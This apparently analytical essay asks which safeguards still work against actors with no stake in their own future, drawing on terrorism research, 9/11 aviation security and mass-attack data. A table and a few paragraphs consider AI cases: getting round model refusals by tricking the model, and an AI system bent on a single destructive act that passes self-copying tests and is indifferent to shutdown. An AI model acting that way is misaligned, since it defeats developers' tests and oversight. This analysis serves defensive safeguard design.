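A penalty can also fail against someone who cares about the future. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that cannot pay for all the harm they may cause. An injurer with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because the court can collect only $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, since it would never have to pay most of them. Shavell also shows that when injurers must pay for any accident they cause, those with few enough assets take no care, and care rises with wealth.

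In the attack inequality, L therefore can't exceed what the actor has to lose. Suppose the threatened penalty is still 20, but the actor has only 4 to lose. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and total costs are 4.2, so the actor attacks for a gain of 5 even at w = 1. Raising the official penalty from 20 to 200 would not change that. The cap also matters for someone who has already committed a serious crime. Garoupa and colleagues would reserve the maximum penalty for the most harmful terrorist acts, because a person who already faces it has no further penalty to fear for doing something worse.

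Shavell's remedies show how hard it is to get round the cap by financial means:

- **Compulsory insurance** makes injurers pay for the expected harm in advance. If insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are, however, it may make them less careful than before.
- **Minimum assets** keep people who could never pay out of a risky activity. Shavell (2005) later studied this requirement in more detail. It also shuts out some who should be allowed in, such as a chemical firm that could pay its expected losses of $100,000 but does not hold $2 million.
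- **Liability for others**, such as parent companies and employers, helps to the extent that they have assets of their own and can control the injurer.
- **Safety regulation** requires precautions before the activity starts, so it does not rely on collecting money afterwards.
- **Criminal punishment** adds liberty to the things an injurer can lose.

Shavell was writing about accidents, and someone planning an attack would not apply for a licence or buy insurance. Of the measures on the list, precautions that are in place before anything happens carry over best to attacks.

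The term wrL is zero if any of its factors is zero. A nihilistic actor may not care about the future, in which case w is zero. The tourist with the forged banknote does care about the future but will soon be out of reach, so r is close to zero. A martyr may love his life, but once he is dead there is nothing left to take from him, so L is zero. Heavier sentences fail against all three. An extradition treaty would help against the tourist by raising r, but it wouldn't help against the other two.

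### The test

One way to test a safeguard is to imagine the same actor, with the same plan, skills, knowledge and resources, but with no stake in its own future, so that it gives no weight to prison, money, reputation or continued operation after the act. If the safeguard would not make the act less likely to happen or to succeed, it is payoff-dependent. In the model, the test is to set w to 0 and check whether the safeguard still affects the outcome.

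Only the actor's stake in the future should change. People who picture a suicidal attacker may also assume that the attacker is confused or incompetent, and then credit the safeguard with stopping someone who would have failed anyway.

In the table, two-person authorisation means that no one can carry out a dangerous action without a second person's approval. DNA-order screening means that companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism. A model refusal means that an AI system declines to help with a harmful request. Tests for self-copying check whether an AI system can or will copy itself to another computer.

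| Safeguard | What it acts on | Does it still work if the actor has no stake in its own future? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties | r and L | No, as a threat. Prison still confines whoever is in it. |
| Liability | L, up to what the actor owns | No. It may lead employers or insurers to keep a closer watch. |
| Account bans | L after the act, q before it | Only if the ban comes before the harm and the actor can't easily open another account. |
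| Identity checks for tracing | r | No. They help investigators find the actor afterwards. |
| Identity checks for screening | q | Yes, if something in the person's record gives them away. |
| Retaliation by rivals | L | No, unless the actor cares about others who would suffer. |
| Compute monitoring | q | Yes, if the harm needs a lot of computing and someone can stop the job in time. |
| Tests of AI for self-copying | q | Partly. An AI system may have no need to copy itself. |
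| Threats of shutdown | L | No, once the system's task is done. Shutting it down in time does work. |
| Promised payment | The value of not attacking | No, if the money goes to the actor. Perhaps, if it goes to something the actor values. |
| Two-person authorisation | q | Yes, unless the actor deceives or recruits the second person. |
| DNA-order screening | q | Yes, if the supplier recognises the sequence and no other supplier will make it. |
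| Model refusals | q | Yes, unless the actor tricks the model or finds help elsewhere. |

For several entries, the answer depends on when the safeguard takes effect. Banning an account while someone is still asking an AI model how to build a weapon removes a tool they need, but banning it after the attack removes something they have finished using. Similarly, ending an AI system's run halfway through a harmful action stops the action even if the system is content to be shut down, while a threat to end the run later works only if the system objects to being shut down.

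Identity checks can deter attackers or block them. A chemical supplier that copies each buyer's passport makes it easier for police to find a poisoner afterwards, which deters only poisoners who care about being caught. A supplier that checks the passport against a list of dangerous people before handing over the chemicals may stop the sale, though a first-time attacker with a clean record will pass.

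A promised payment works only if the actor both wants the money and believes it will be paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain if they helped each other, but neither expects the other to return the favour once his own harvest is in, so both lose their crops. An actor who agrees not to attack in exchange for money next year has to trust the payer in the same way. Paying in advance solves that problem but leaves the actor free to take the money and attack.

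A second version of the test also sets v to 0, so that the actor cares about nothing that outlasts the act. A threat to a martyr's movement passes the first version, because he still values the movement, but fails the second, where it no longer deters him. Guards and locked doors pass both. If a defender does not know whether an attacker is self-sacrificing or nihilistic, safeguards that pass both versions are the safer choice.

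A safeguard can pass the test and still be weak. A DNA supplier whose screening catches one dangerous order in fifty gets a "yes", though the screening barely changes q. Safeguards that fail the test, such as criminal penalties, can still be useful. Most people have a good deal to lose, and the penalties may be why many of them never plan an attack. A government that abolished prison sentences because suicide bombers ignore them would lose that deterrent against everyone else.

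### Harm that needs little preparation

Compute monitoring passes the test but, like any safeguard that watches for a build-up of resources, it may miss a harmful act that needs little money, equipment or computing power. A safeguard can have this weakness whether or not it depends on future payoffs.

Suppose each step of preparation gives the authorities a 10% chance of noticing, independently of the other steps. A plot with 20 steps has a 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% chance of going unnoticed. If its chance of success would otherwise be 0.5, monitoring reduces q to about 0.06, which in the example is too low to be worth attempting. A plot with two steps has an 81% chance of going unnoticed, so q is still about 0.4 and the actor attacks. The outcomes differ because of the number of steps, not the authorities' alertness or the actor's attitude to its future.

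A fine for hiding large purchases of computing hardware deters only buyers who mind paying, and it never applies to someone who needs a single laptop. A prison sentence for murder likewise deters only people who mind going to prison, but it applies however long the killing took to prepare. Two-person authorisation has neither weakness, because the second person's approval is still necessary even if the first person decided to act that morning and doesn't expect to live until the evening.

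Tests for self-copying show how the second weakness can mislead a developer. A power-seeking AI system has good reason to copy itself, but a system whose goal is a single destructive act may have no use for copies if it already has the access it needs. It could pass the test without hiding anything, and the developer might take the result as evidence that the system is safe when the test checked for only one kind of danger.

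Watchers can try to make up for this by lowering the threshold at which they investigate, but small preparations look much like ordinary activity. If a company handles a million computing jobs a day and wrongly flags 1% of them, its staff must look into 10,000 false alarms daily. Checks on the final step avoid much of this problem. A laboratory that requires two people to open its store of dangerous viruses does not need to detect planning, because anyone who wants a sample has to open the store.

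## Suicide terrorism and the limits of deterrence

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of the terrorist network al-Qaida hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Some of the safeguards in US aviation security worked only against attackers who wanted to survive the flight.

### Aviation rules before September 11

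*The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, a staff statement of the 9/11 Commission, describes seven layers of defence. The hijackers had to get past four of them: intelligence about threats, passenger prescreening, the security checkpoint and security on board.

Prescreening began with a list of people the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told airlines to bar or search. A computer program called CAPPS then picked out "selectees" who might pose a threat, along with some passengers at random. The airline either scanned a selectee's checked bags for explosives or kept them off the plane until the selectee had boarded. It did not search the selectee's body or hand luggage any more closely than anyone else's.

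Holding back a checked bag when its owner does not board protects a plane from a bomber who wants to survive. This safeguard is payoff-dependent because it does nothing against a bomber who is willing to board. Scanning bags is not payoff-dependent, because a scanner can find a bomb whether or not the owner boards.

FAA officials saw non-suicide bombing as the greatest risk to domestic flights because of earlier attacks and plots. Explosives smuggled in luggage had destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, the last major terrorist attack on a US airliner, and a plot uncovered in Manila in 1995 also relied mainly on explosives. Officials also thought the checkpoints were working, since nobody had hijacked or bombed a domestic flight in over a decade, although government auditors had been reporting serious weaknesses for twenty years. The FAA had considered suicide hijacking by March 1998, but in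 2000 and early 2001 it told airlines and airports that it had "no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction".

Airlines trained their crews not to fight hijackers, and to discourage passengers from trying, so that the plane could land safely. This is sensible if hijackers want to trade hostages for money or prisoners, because they then need living passengers and somewhere to land. If they intend to crash the plane, cooperating helps them do it.

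| Safeguard | What it assumed | How the hijackers got past it |
|---|---|---|
| No-fly list | The FAA would know who was dangerous | The list had fewer than 20 names. Two hijackers were on a far longer State Department list, but nobody had given the FAA their names. |
| Holding a selectee's bags until boarding | A bomber would not travel with the bomb | They boarded. |
| Scanning a selectee's bags | The weapon would be a bomb in the hold | They had no bombs in their bags. |
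| Checkpoint searches | Guns, bombs and large knives were the main danger | They probably carried knives with blades under four inches, which the rules allowed. |
| Air marshals | The danger was mostly on international flights | They chose domestic flights. |
| Crew cooperation | Hijackers would want the plane to land | They took the controls themselves. |

The hijackers' willingness to die explains only part of the failure. The rules about holding bags and cooperating with hijackers were the only ones that depended on the attackers wanting to live. The hijackers would have got past the no-fly list and the knife rule just as easily if they had planned to land abroad and go free.

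The 9/11 Commission's documents give different numbers of selectees. The staff statement names nine: three on American Airlines Flight 11, none on United 175, five on American 77 and one on United 93. The *Notes* to the Commission's final report give ten. The difference appears to be Mohamed Atta, who was on Flight 11 but had begun the day with a connecting flight from Portland, Maine. According to the final report (2004), CAPPS selected him in Portland, and the notes add that it apparently did so at random. The staff statement seems to have left him out because it listed only the people selected in Boston. Both totals include two brothers, Nawaf and Salem al Hazmi, whom an airline employee picked out because one had no photo identification and both seemed suspicious, so the computer itself selected eight of the nineteen hijackers, counting Atta.

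Selection stopped none of the ten. Four had checked no bags, so it had no effect on them. The airlines scanned the bags of three others for explosives and held the bags of the remaining three until their owners had boarded.

Without a stricter rule about knives, searching selectees more closely might not have helped much either. At Washington's Dulles airport, three of the five hijackers set off a metal detector, and screeners let them through after checking them with a second detector or a hand-held wand. If screeners had found a short knife, the guidelines would have required them to hand it back.

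The hijackers were ready to die, but they cared about succeeding. They took test flights, and the Commission's staff believe they looked for a method that would work even against a careful screener. A ban on all knives, a crew trained to resist, or the stronger cockpit doors that airlines fitted later would have lowered their chance of success. On United 93, passengers who had learned by phone about the other planes fought back, and the hijackers never reached their target.

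### The case that suicide attackers cannot be deterred

The political scientist Robert Pape argued in *Dying to Win* (2005) that many terrorists are willing to die and so are "not deterred by fear of punishment or of anything else". His data also showed suicide attacks becoming more common, with 41 in the 1980s, 100 in the 1990s and 174 from 2000 to 2003.

Pape is clearly right that the threat of punishment does not deter the bomber. His words "or of anything else" make a broader claim, which his own research gives a reason to doubt. As Trager and Zagorcheva point out, Pape found that groups adopted suicide attacks because the attacks had been remarkably successful at forcing concessions from democracies. Those groups would therefore have a reason to give up suicide attacks if they stopped working.

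Trager and Zagorcheva also argue that sceptics focus too much on the moment just before a bomber acts, and too little on the long preparation and the supporters who have something to lose. The September 11 plotters had to recruit, raise money, obtain visas and learn to fly, and each step gave the authorities a chance to detect them or frighten off a helper.

A milder threat can also deter if it applies early in a plot. Suppose a financier values a successful attack at 10 and thinks a plan that exists only on paper has a 10% chance of success, for an expected gain of 1. If the police have a 20% chance of catching the financier, any penalty above 5 will deter. Once the plan is nearly ready and has a 50% chance of success, the expected gain is 5 and the penalty must exceed 25. A future bomber may likewise be willing to die in an attack that is sure to succeed but not to spend years on one that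 may fail. Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge, however, that early preparations are often the hardest to detect.

### Threatening the cause

Some members of a terrorist group care little about prison or death but a great deal about the group's political goals. States can threaten those goals even when they cannot find the members, for instance by sending money and weapons to the government the group is fighting.

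A threat to join the local war against any group that helps al-Qaida has to come with a promise to stay out if the group refuses. The United States could offer these terms to most of the 42 foreign groups that the US State Department listed as terrorist organisations in 2005, because they were fighting mainly local conflicts. Attacking a group that had refused to help al-Qaida would give it a reason to seek al-Qaida's help.

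To be deterred, a group must also believe the threat. Between 1983 and 1998 the United States experienced about 2,400 terrorist incidents and retaliated with military force three times. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that Osama bin Laden, al-Qaida's leader, may have taken American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia as signs that the country would not accept the losses a stronger response would bring.

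A state facing several groups may be unable to punish them all. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that it threaten to concentrate its resources on whichever group proves most dangerous, so that each tries to be less violent than the others. This could restrain groups that plan to operate for years, but a group staking everything on a single attack would have no reason to hold back.

Israel's conflict with Hezbollah, an armed movement in Lebanon, shows the limits of a bargain of this kind. In 1996 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon to try to break Hezbollah. About 400,000 people fled, and the bombardment killed 102 people sheltering in a United Nations compound, but Hezbollah kept firing rockets throughout. The United States then brokered an agreement in which Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel and Israel promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva, writing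 in the winter of 2005–06, judged that the agreement had generally succeeded in limiting the conflict. In July 2006, according to *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* (Berman and Laitin 2008), Hezbollah kidnapped Israeli soldiers patrolling inside Israel, Israel replied with air strikes, and Hezbollah fired rockets at Israeli civilians for a month. The agreement may have saved lives for ten years, but both sides were still able to break it.

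Trager and Zagorcheva accept that bargaining fails when a group will run any risk for its goals and those goals are the exact opposite of what the state wants. They think that, for the United States, only parts of al-Qaida fit this description. Such a group may appear deterred while it prepares a bigger attack, like the attacker in the earlier example who does better to wait a year.

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that making attacks less likely to succeed can influence even groups that use suicide attacks. Al-Qaida bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because American buildings in the Middle East were better protected. Critics took this as proof that guarding one target merely moves the attack to another. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that terrorists would probably attack more often if the most valuable targets were easy to hit. That is plausible, but the bombings of the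 less protected embassies still killed more than 200 people.

### Why groups use suicide attackers

Protecting a target can also change how a group attacks it. Berman and Laitin call a target "hard" if it is difficult to destroy and then escape. In a suicide attack, the group loses a committed member and must explain the death to the family. An ordinary attacker may survive to fight again, but if the police capture the attacker, they can use interrogation to find the rest of the group.

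The group's choice can be put in simplified form. Let V be the value to the group of a successful attack from which its network stays hidden, p the chance that guards catch an ordinary attacker, and Z the cost of losing a suicide attacker. If capture means that the attack fails and the group is exposed, an ordinary attack is worth (1 − p)V. If a suicide attack is sure to succeed, it is worth V − Z. The group prefers the suicide attack when

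pV > Z.

With V = 10 and Z = 3, it does so once p exceeds 30%. Better policing can therefore make suicide attacks more attractive relative to ordinary ones, depending on where police encounter the attacker. Pursuing people as they escape raises p but does not affect someone who does not intend to escape, whereas stopping people on their way in lowers the chance that either kind of attack succeeds.

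Berman and Laitin tested the idea by comparing attacks on Israelis in the West Bank and Gaza with attacks inside Israel between September 2000 and July 2003. In the West Bank and Gaza, attackers could ambush soldiers and settlers on exposed roads and disappear into the local population. The Israeli army recorded 17,405 attacks of all kinds there, and suicide attacks killed eight people. To strike inside Israel, attackers had to get through checkpoints and could expect Israelis to notice their accent or appearance. The army recorded only 730 attacks there, but suicide attacks killed 401 people.

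The contrast is very large and in the predicted direction, but it is not a clean test. The figures count deaths from suicide attacks, not the attacks themselves, and a bomb on a crowded Israeli bus will kill more people than one at a roadside army post. The non-suicide attacks range from shootings to stone-throwing. Groups may also have preferred to send bombers into Israel for political reasons.

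Other cases fit the argument that suicide attacks are used against hard targets. Japan began using kamikaze pilots in the Second World War only after American ships had become too hard to attack conventionally. Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement behind many of the suicide bombings in Israel, used ordinary fighters against the Palestinian Authority's weak forces in Gaza in June 2007 and won quickly.

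Berman and Laitin also found that about 90% of suicide attacks in their data targeted people of a different religion from the attackers, while only 18% of civil wars were fought mainly between religious groups. They argue that guards can more easily spot an attacker who looks or speaks differently, which makes the target harder to attack. Recent attacks fit this explanation less well. According to HSToday's *The Global Trajectory of Suicide Terrorism* (2025), Afghanistan and Somalia had the most suicide bombings between 2018 and 2024, and the ten most active groups were all Islamist. Both countries are overwhelmingly Muslim, so religious difference can't explain why most of the targets there were hard to attack.

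A group planning a suicide attack also risks betrayal by its other members. Anyone who knows the plan can sell it to the authorities, who will pay more the more valuable the target is. Berman and Laitin argue that groups which run clinics, schools and welfare services have an advantage here, because members who betray them lose those services for themselves and their families. In data on international attacks between 1968 and 2006, Hamas and Hezbollah, which both provide such services, killed an average of 5.4 people per attack. Other groups active in the region killed an average of 2.3. Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which has much the same theology as Hamas but no welfare network, killed 2.9. Because the comparison includes only two groups that provide services, other differences between them and the rest could explain the gap.

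If Berman and Laitin are right, a government could weaken such groups by providing good schools, health care and jobs itself. A bomber's accomplices would then have less to lose by leaving or informing on the plot, so the policy could work even if no incentive would sway the bomber.

### House demolitions during the second intifada

The harshest way to threaten what an attacker leaves behind is to punish the family. Trager and Zagorcheva mention threats to relatives only briefly, and warn that they may well increase support for the terrorists' cause. Israel has carried out such threats by demolishing the homes of suicide attackers and of people it suspected or convicted of taking part in attacks. It does so under a British emergency regulation from 1945. The Israeli army demolished almost 1,400 houses in the late 1960s and almost 500 between 1988 and 1992. It stopped in 1998 and resumed in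 October 2001, during the second intifada, a Palestinian uprising that began in 2000.

Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, tested whether these punitive demolitions reduced suicide attacks. They used the dates and places of 628 demolitions and the home districts of 150 suicide attackers between October 2000 and December 2005. For each of 16 districts, they compared the number of demolitions in one month with the number of attackers from that district in the next. Violent districts have more attackers and more demolitions, which can make it look as if demolitions cause attacks. They therefore compared each district with itself over time and adjusted for years that were more violent everywhere.

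Each additional punitive demolition was followed by about 6% fewer attackers from the same district in the next month. An increase of one standard deviation, or about two houses, was followed by 11.7% fewer. The effect faded after a month, and demolitions elsewhere in the region had no clear effect.

In absolute terms the reduction is small. The districts produced 150 attackers in 63 months, or about one per district every seven months. At that average rate, the army would have had to demolish more than a hundred houses, each home to six or seven people on average, to prevent one person from becoming an attacker. It would have had to demolish fewer in the most violent districts, where there were more attacks to prevent.

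The army also demolished houses because of their location, regardless of who lived in them, such as those along the Egyptian border or near Israeli settlements. The study covers 1,172 of these "precautionary" demolitions in 2004 and 2005. An increase of one standard deviation, about eight houses, was followed by 48.7% more attackers from the district. This estimate is much less certain than the first. It is statistically significant only at the district level, and only if the analysis leaves out Rafah, a border city where the army demolished more than 600 houses in 2004. There were also only 28 attackers in those two years.

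The two results fit the earlier point that a threat works only if the loss depends on what the attacker does. A young man can spare his family a punitive demolition by not attacking, but he can't save a house that stands too close to the border, and losing it may give him a new reason to attack. The evidence on curfews, which also affect everyone, is consistent with this, since each extra day under curfew was followed by about 6% more attackers. Killings of suspected militants had no clear effect.

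Benmelech and colleagues interpret the fall in suicide attacks after punitive demolitions as deterrence. Alternatively, the army may have incapacitated local cells by arresting their members at about the same time. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers excluded demolitions that came soon after an attack, when other military operations were most likely. This makes arrests a less likely explanation but does not rule them out, because the study had no data on arrests by district.

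Relatives may also have prevented some attacks. According to The New Republic, Udi Shani, the general who led an Israeli review of the policy, said that most of the military and security professionals supported it because they had seen families turn in would-be attackers. The review still opposed the policy, partly for moral reasons and partly because of public relations concerns.

Even if punitive demolitions prevent attacks, a government may not be entitled to use them. They are a collective punishment, because they make a family homeless for what one member did, and a suicide attacker is already dead when the demolition happens. Human rights organisations have argued before Israel's Supreme Court that the practice is a war crime. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying state from destroying property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. Israeli officials say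 demolitions fall within this exception, and the court has repeatedly declined to interfere.

Opponents also argue that demolitions increase hatred of Israel and so lead to more violence. The study found that the effect on suicide attacks shrank towards zero over six months, with no sign of a later increase. But it did not measure other kinds of attack, which Benmelech and colleagues warn may have risen, and its month-to-month comparison could not detect resentment that builds up over years. The researchers conclude that such measures have only a limited effect, and that politics does more to start and end campaigns of suicide attacks.

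### Who decides on a suicide attack

The attackers in the Israeli data seldom acted alone. For 114 of the 150, Benmelech and colleagues knew where the local commander who sent them was based, and in 103 of those cases it was the attacker's own district. The psychologist Ariel Merari, whom Berman and Laitin cite, interviewed Palestinians whose suicide attacks had failed and found them psychologically healthy. None gave religion or rewards in the afterlife as the main motive. If such people are available in most conflicts, as Berman and Laitin suspect, the number of suicide attacks depends less on how many people are willing to die than on whether organisations want to use them.

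Recent figures support this. Data from the Global Terrorism Trends and Analysis Center, reported by HSToday, show that suicide bombings fell from 306 in 2018 to 100 in 2023 and 55 in 2024, the latest year in the series. Over the whole period, the number of people killed or injured fell from 7,650 to 1,338, but the average per bombing barely changed, from 25 to 24. Earlier totals come from a different source and are not strictly comparable, but they also suggest that the tactic was once far more common. *Suicide Attacks in 2014* (Schweitzer, Levin and Yogev, 2015) counted 592 attacks, and *Suicide Attacks in 2016* (Schweitzer, Mendelboim and Rosner, 2017) counted 469.

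Fear of punishment probably did not cause the decline. The Taliban, who had carried out many of the bombings in Afghanistan, took over the country in 2021 and no longer had a government to overthrow. Other groups switched to drones, rockets and remotely detonated explosives, which can reach a well-protected target without the group losing a member. In some countries suicide bombings increased, rising in Pakistan from 7 in 2021 to 31 in 2023 and in Nigeria from 1 in 2022 to 12 in 2024.

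In all these cases, commanders could decide whether to send a bomber, use a drone or call off the attack. Commanders usually expect to survive and have a movement to protect, so threats and offers may influence them even if the bomber doesn't care. Threats and offers may also influence financiers who could lose their money and relatives who could call the police. An attacker who plans, pays for and carries out an attack alone has no commander or financier, so there are far fewer people to deter.

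## Lone attackers who expect to die

Most of the threats and offers that can influence a terrorist group do not work on a lone attacker, who may have no organisation to protect, no demands to bargain over and no successors to retaliate against.

If the attacker also dies, the punishment term in the earlier model, wrL, is zero. The term for losses that outlast the attacker, vsM, shrinks to cover only losses the attacker still cares about, perhaps harm to a parent or a reputation. A defender can still make the attack less likely to succeed (a lower q) or harder to prepare (a higher c), and may also be able to make it less attractive (a lower G), for instance by settling the dispute behind it.

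### How many mass attackers plan to die

*Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023), a study by the US Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center, covers 173 attacks in the United States between 2016 and 2020. Each harmed at least three people besides the attacker, in a place such as a shop, street or school. They killed 513 people and injured 1,234. Lone attackers carried out 168 of the attacks (97%).

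| What ended the attack | Attacker died | Police arrested the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker stopped unprompted | 44, including 42 suicides | 53 |
| Police intervened | 24 | 14 |
| Bystanders intervened | 5 | 13 |
| The weapon failed or the vehicle crashed | 0 | 19 |
| Total | 73 (42%) | 99 (57%) |

One further case was unclear. Not all of the 73 had planned to die. In 33 attacks (19%), the researchers found statements or behaviour showing that the attacker did not expect to survive. Eighteen of these attackers killed themselves, including two who counted their shots and kept the last bullets for themselves. That leaves 24 suicides with no such sign in the public record, so 19% is probably too low. Adding the 24 to the 33 gives a third of all the attacks, but this may be too high, because some people decide to die only when the police have found them. For example, one man killed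 three people at the restaurant where he worked, destroyed a computer that he thought held footage of the shooting, and fled. About nine hours later, as police closed in, he shot himself, but he survived and went to prison.

Attackers who expected to live did not necessarily fear punishment. Thirteen rang the emergency services during or after the attack and identified themselves. The man who killed five newspaper employees in June 2018 had bought a lifetime chess membership a few days earlier to prepare for prison. He had first considered attacking a court of appeals but dropped the idea because of the police there. The prospect of a long sentence (L) did not stop him, and the police, who lowered his chance of success (q) only at the court, led him to choose another target.

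All these figures describe people whom penalties had failed to stop. They give no indication of how many others the penalties deterred.

Intervention can limit the harm even when the attacker does not want to escape. Of the attackers with particular victims in mind, 78% stopped on their own, compared with 42% of the rest. Someone shooting at random is therefore more likely to continue until somebody intervenes, and a faster response can save lives. But there was little time to intervene in the 38% of attacks that ended quickly, such as one in which a man fired 12 shots in five seconds and walked away.

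### Warnings before the attack

Many attackers worried other people long before they acted. The National Threat Assessment Center found that 136 of the 180 attackers (76%) had behaved or communicated in ways that caused concern, and 102 (57%) had made someone fear for the safety of the attacker, themselves or others. Sixty-one had alarmed people with threats or disturbing messages.

Fifty-one attackers (28%) left final messages or put their affairs in order. Some ended a lease, gave away possessions or stopped buying food for a pet. A man who blew himself up in a city centre on Christmas Day 2020 had given away his house and his car in the preceding weeks. Attackers who expect to die have no further use for a home or a car, so their indifference to survival may itself produce warning signs. Suicidal people who mean no harm to anyone else do the same things, so a person wrongly suspected of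 planning an attack may still be at risk of suicide.

Warning signs often went unreported or prompted no action. The researchers judged that 116 attackers had said or done something that should have brought an immediate response, such as making threats. In 39 of these cases nobody told anyone who could act, but in others somebody did. Lawyers for the family of a 21-year-old Texan say his mother rang the local police days after he bought a rifle in 2019 because she was worried about his age and inexperience. The officer told her that he owned the gun legally and did not ask for his name. The authorities allege that he killed 23 people at a superstore weeks later.

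An attacker's indifference to the future may not be permanent. A quarter of the attackers had previously experienced suicidal thoughts. For 49%, the most recent known setback, such as an arrest, an eviction or the loss of a job, came within a month of the attack, and for 18% it came on the same day. If despair follows a recent loss, treatment, money or help with a dispute might restore some of the weight, w, that a person gives to their own future, and threats of punishment would matter to them again. The study recommends such help but can't show how well it works, since many people lose jobs and homes without attacking anyone and the study had no comparison group.

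### The dispute over "nihilistic violent extremism"

In court filings from 2025, the FBI describes some attackers as "nihilistic violent extremists". It defines them as people who commit crimes "in furtherance of political, social, or religious goals" that stem mainly from hatred of society and a desire to cause its collapse through indiscriminate chaos.

Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism* defends the category because investigators had struggled for years to classify attackers who cared more about violence than about any doctrine, and a common term helps different offices work together. It also cites the terrorism scholar Simon Purdue, who warned in 2022 that nihilism wears away the instinct for self-preservation, which he considered the last barrier keeping many extremists from mass violence. His claim is plausible for the minority of attackers who planned to die, but testing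 it would require data on people who hold nihilistic views and never attack.

In *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, published by Just Security, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, object to the FBI's definition. They call violence nihilistic when it has no ideological aim, for example when the attacker wants excitement or notoriety online. By that standard, the FBI's definition contradicts itself because it requires a political, social or religious goal. They also consider the definition too broad, since jihadists and white supremacists hate existing society too, and many hope to see it collapse.

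The FBI applied the label to a Wisconsin teenager who killed his mother and stepfather in 2025 as part of a plan to assassinate Donald Trump and "save the white race". Jacob Ware of the Council on Foreign Relations warned in an interview with Sherman (2025) that such a broad term could hide the influence of white supremacy. The teenager was also not strictly nihilistic, because he wanted a political revolution and cared what came after it. According to investigators, he killed his parents to get the money and independence his plan required, which is closer to how a power-seeking actor behaves.

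ISD's usage is also looser than the strict sense. It covers school shooters who die hoping an online forum will admire them, even though they, like the fame-seeking killer discussed earlier, still value something that outlasts the act.

People often misquote the number of FBI cases involving nihilistic violent extremism. In September 2025 the bureau's director, Kash Patel, told a Senate committee that it had 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations, "a large chunk" of which concerned this kind of extremism. NCITE's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), a briefing from a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska, puts the number of open investigations in this category at over 250. Baumgartner's *Killing for Nothing* (2025) says that each of the FBI's 55 field offices has more than 250 cases involving 764, an online network that coerces children into harming themselves.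 That would make nearly 14,000 cases, which is hard to reconcile with Patel's total. About 250 across all the offices seems more likely.

In ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*, Zoschak and Keneally (2026) identified 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots linked to extremism, online radicalisation or a grievance. They classed 16 of the 74 as nihilistic, more than any other known motive, and these killed six people. Islamic State supporters accounted for six incidents and 14 deaths, all 14 in one attack in New Orleans. The motive was unknown or unclear in 32 incidents, so the true share of any motive could be quite different.

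Some of these plots can be stopped. Twelve of the nihilistic incidents involved the "True Crime Community", an online fandom whose most extreme members admire mass killers. Seven of the 12 were plots that never became attacks. Nobody can know how many of the seven plotters would have carried out an attack.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On May 17, 2025, a 25-year-old man set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people.

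The bomber made a moral argument in his writings, although the FBI said he had "nihilistic ideations". He called himself a promortalist, someone who thinks it is better for living beings to die sooner rather than later because life involves suffering. Baumgartner points out that this kind of belief includes a duty to end suffering, whereas nihilism denies that such duties exist. In posts that the ISD analysts believe he wrote, the bomber called nihilists "sociopathic". Zoschak and Keneally therefore classified the attack under anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong, rather than nihilism.

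He was therefore a self-sacrificing actor, like the negative utilitarians discussed earlier. That made him no easier to deter, since a government can hardly threaten the cause of someone who wants all life to end. The distinction is more useful for detection, because police who monitor only forums that celebrate school shooters may miss forums that debate whether life is worth living.

The bomber did not act entirely alone. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, prosecutors alleged that a 32-year-old who shared his views sent him explosive materials, spent two weeks at his home, and ran experiments with him. The bomber had researched explosives three days before that visit, according to records from an AI chat application. The announcement does not identify the application or describe its answers, so it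 is unclear how much the AI helped or what a refusal would have changed.

The alleged supplier flew to Europe four days after the bombing. Polish authorities detained him, and US agents arrested him when he arrived in New York. He faced up to 15 years in prison on the original charge. He died at a federal detention centre in Los Angeles on June 24, 2025, before the allegations could be tested at trial. Kent Reporter's *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide* reports the medical examiner's finding of suicide. If the allegations were true, the law could threaten the supplier with prison, which meant nothing to the bomber, but that threat did not prevent the shipments.

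### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. She then killed five children and a staff member at her former school before taking her own life (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who found a violation of the company's rules but no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for telling the police. After the authorities released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, although the company had a system for spotting banned users who sign up again.

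By then the company had changed its criteria for referral. Reviewers now allow for the possibility that someone planning violence will not mention a target, method or time to a chatbot, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O’Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, periodic reviews of alert thresholds, and referrals to local helplines for users in distress.

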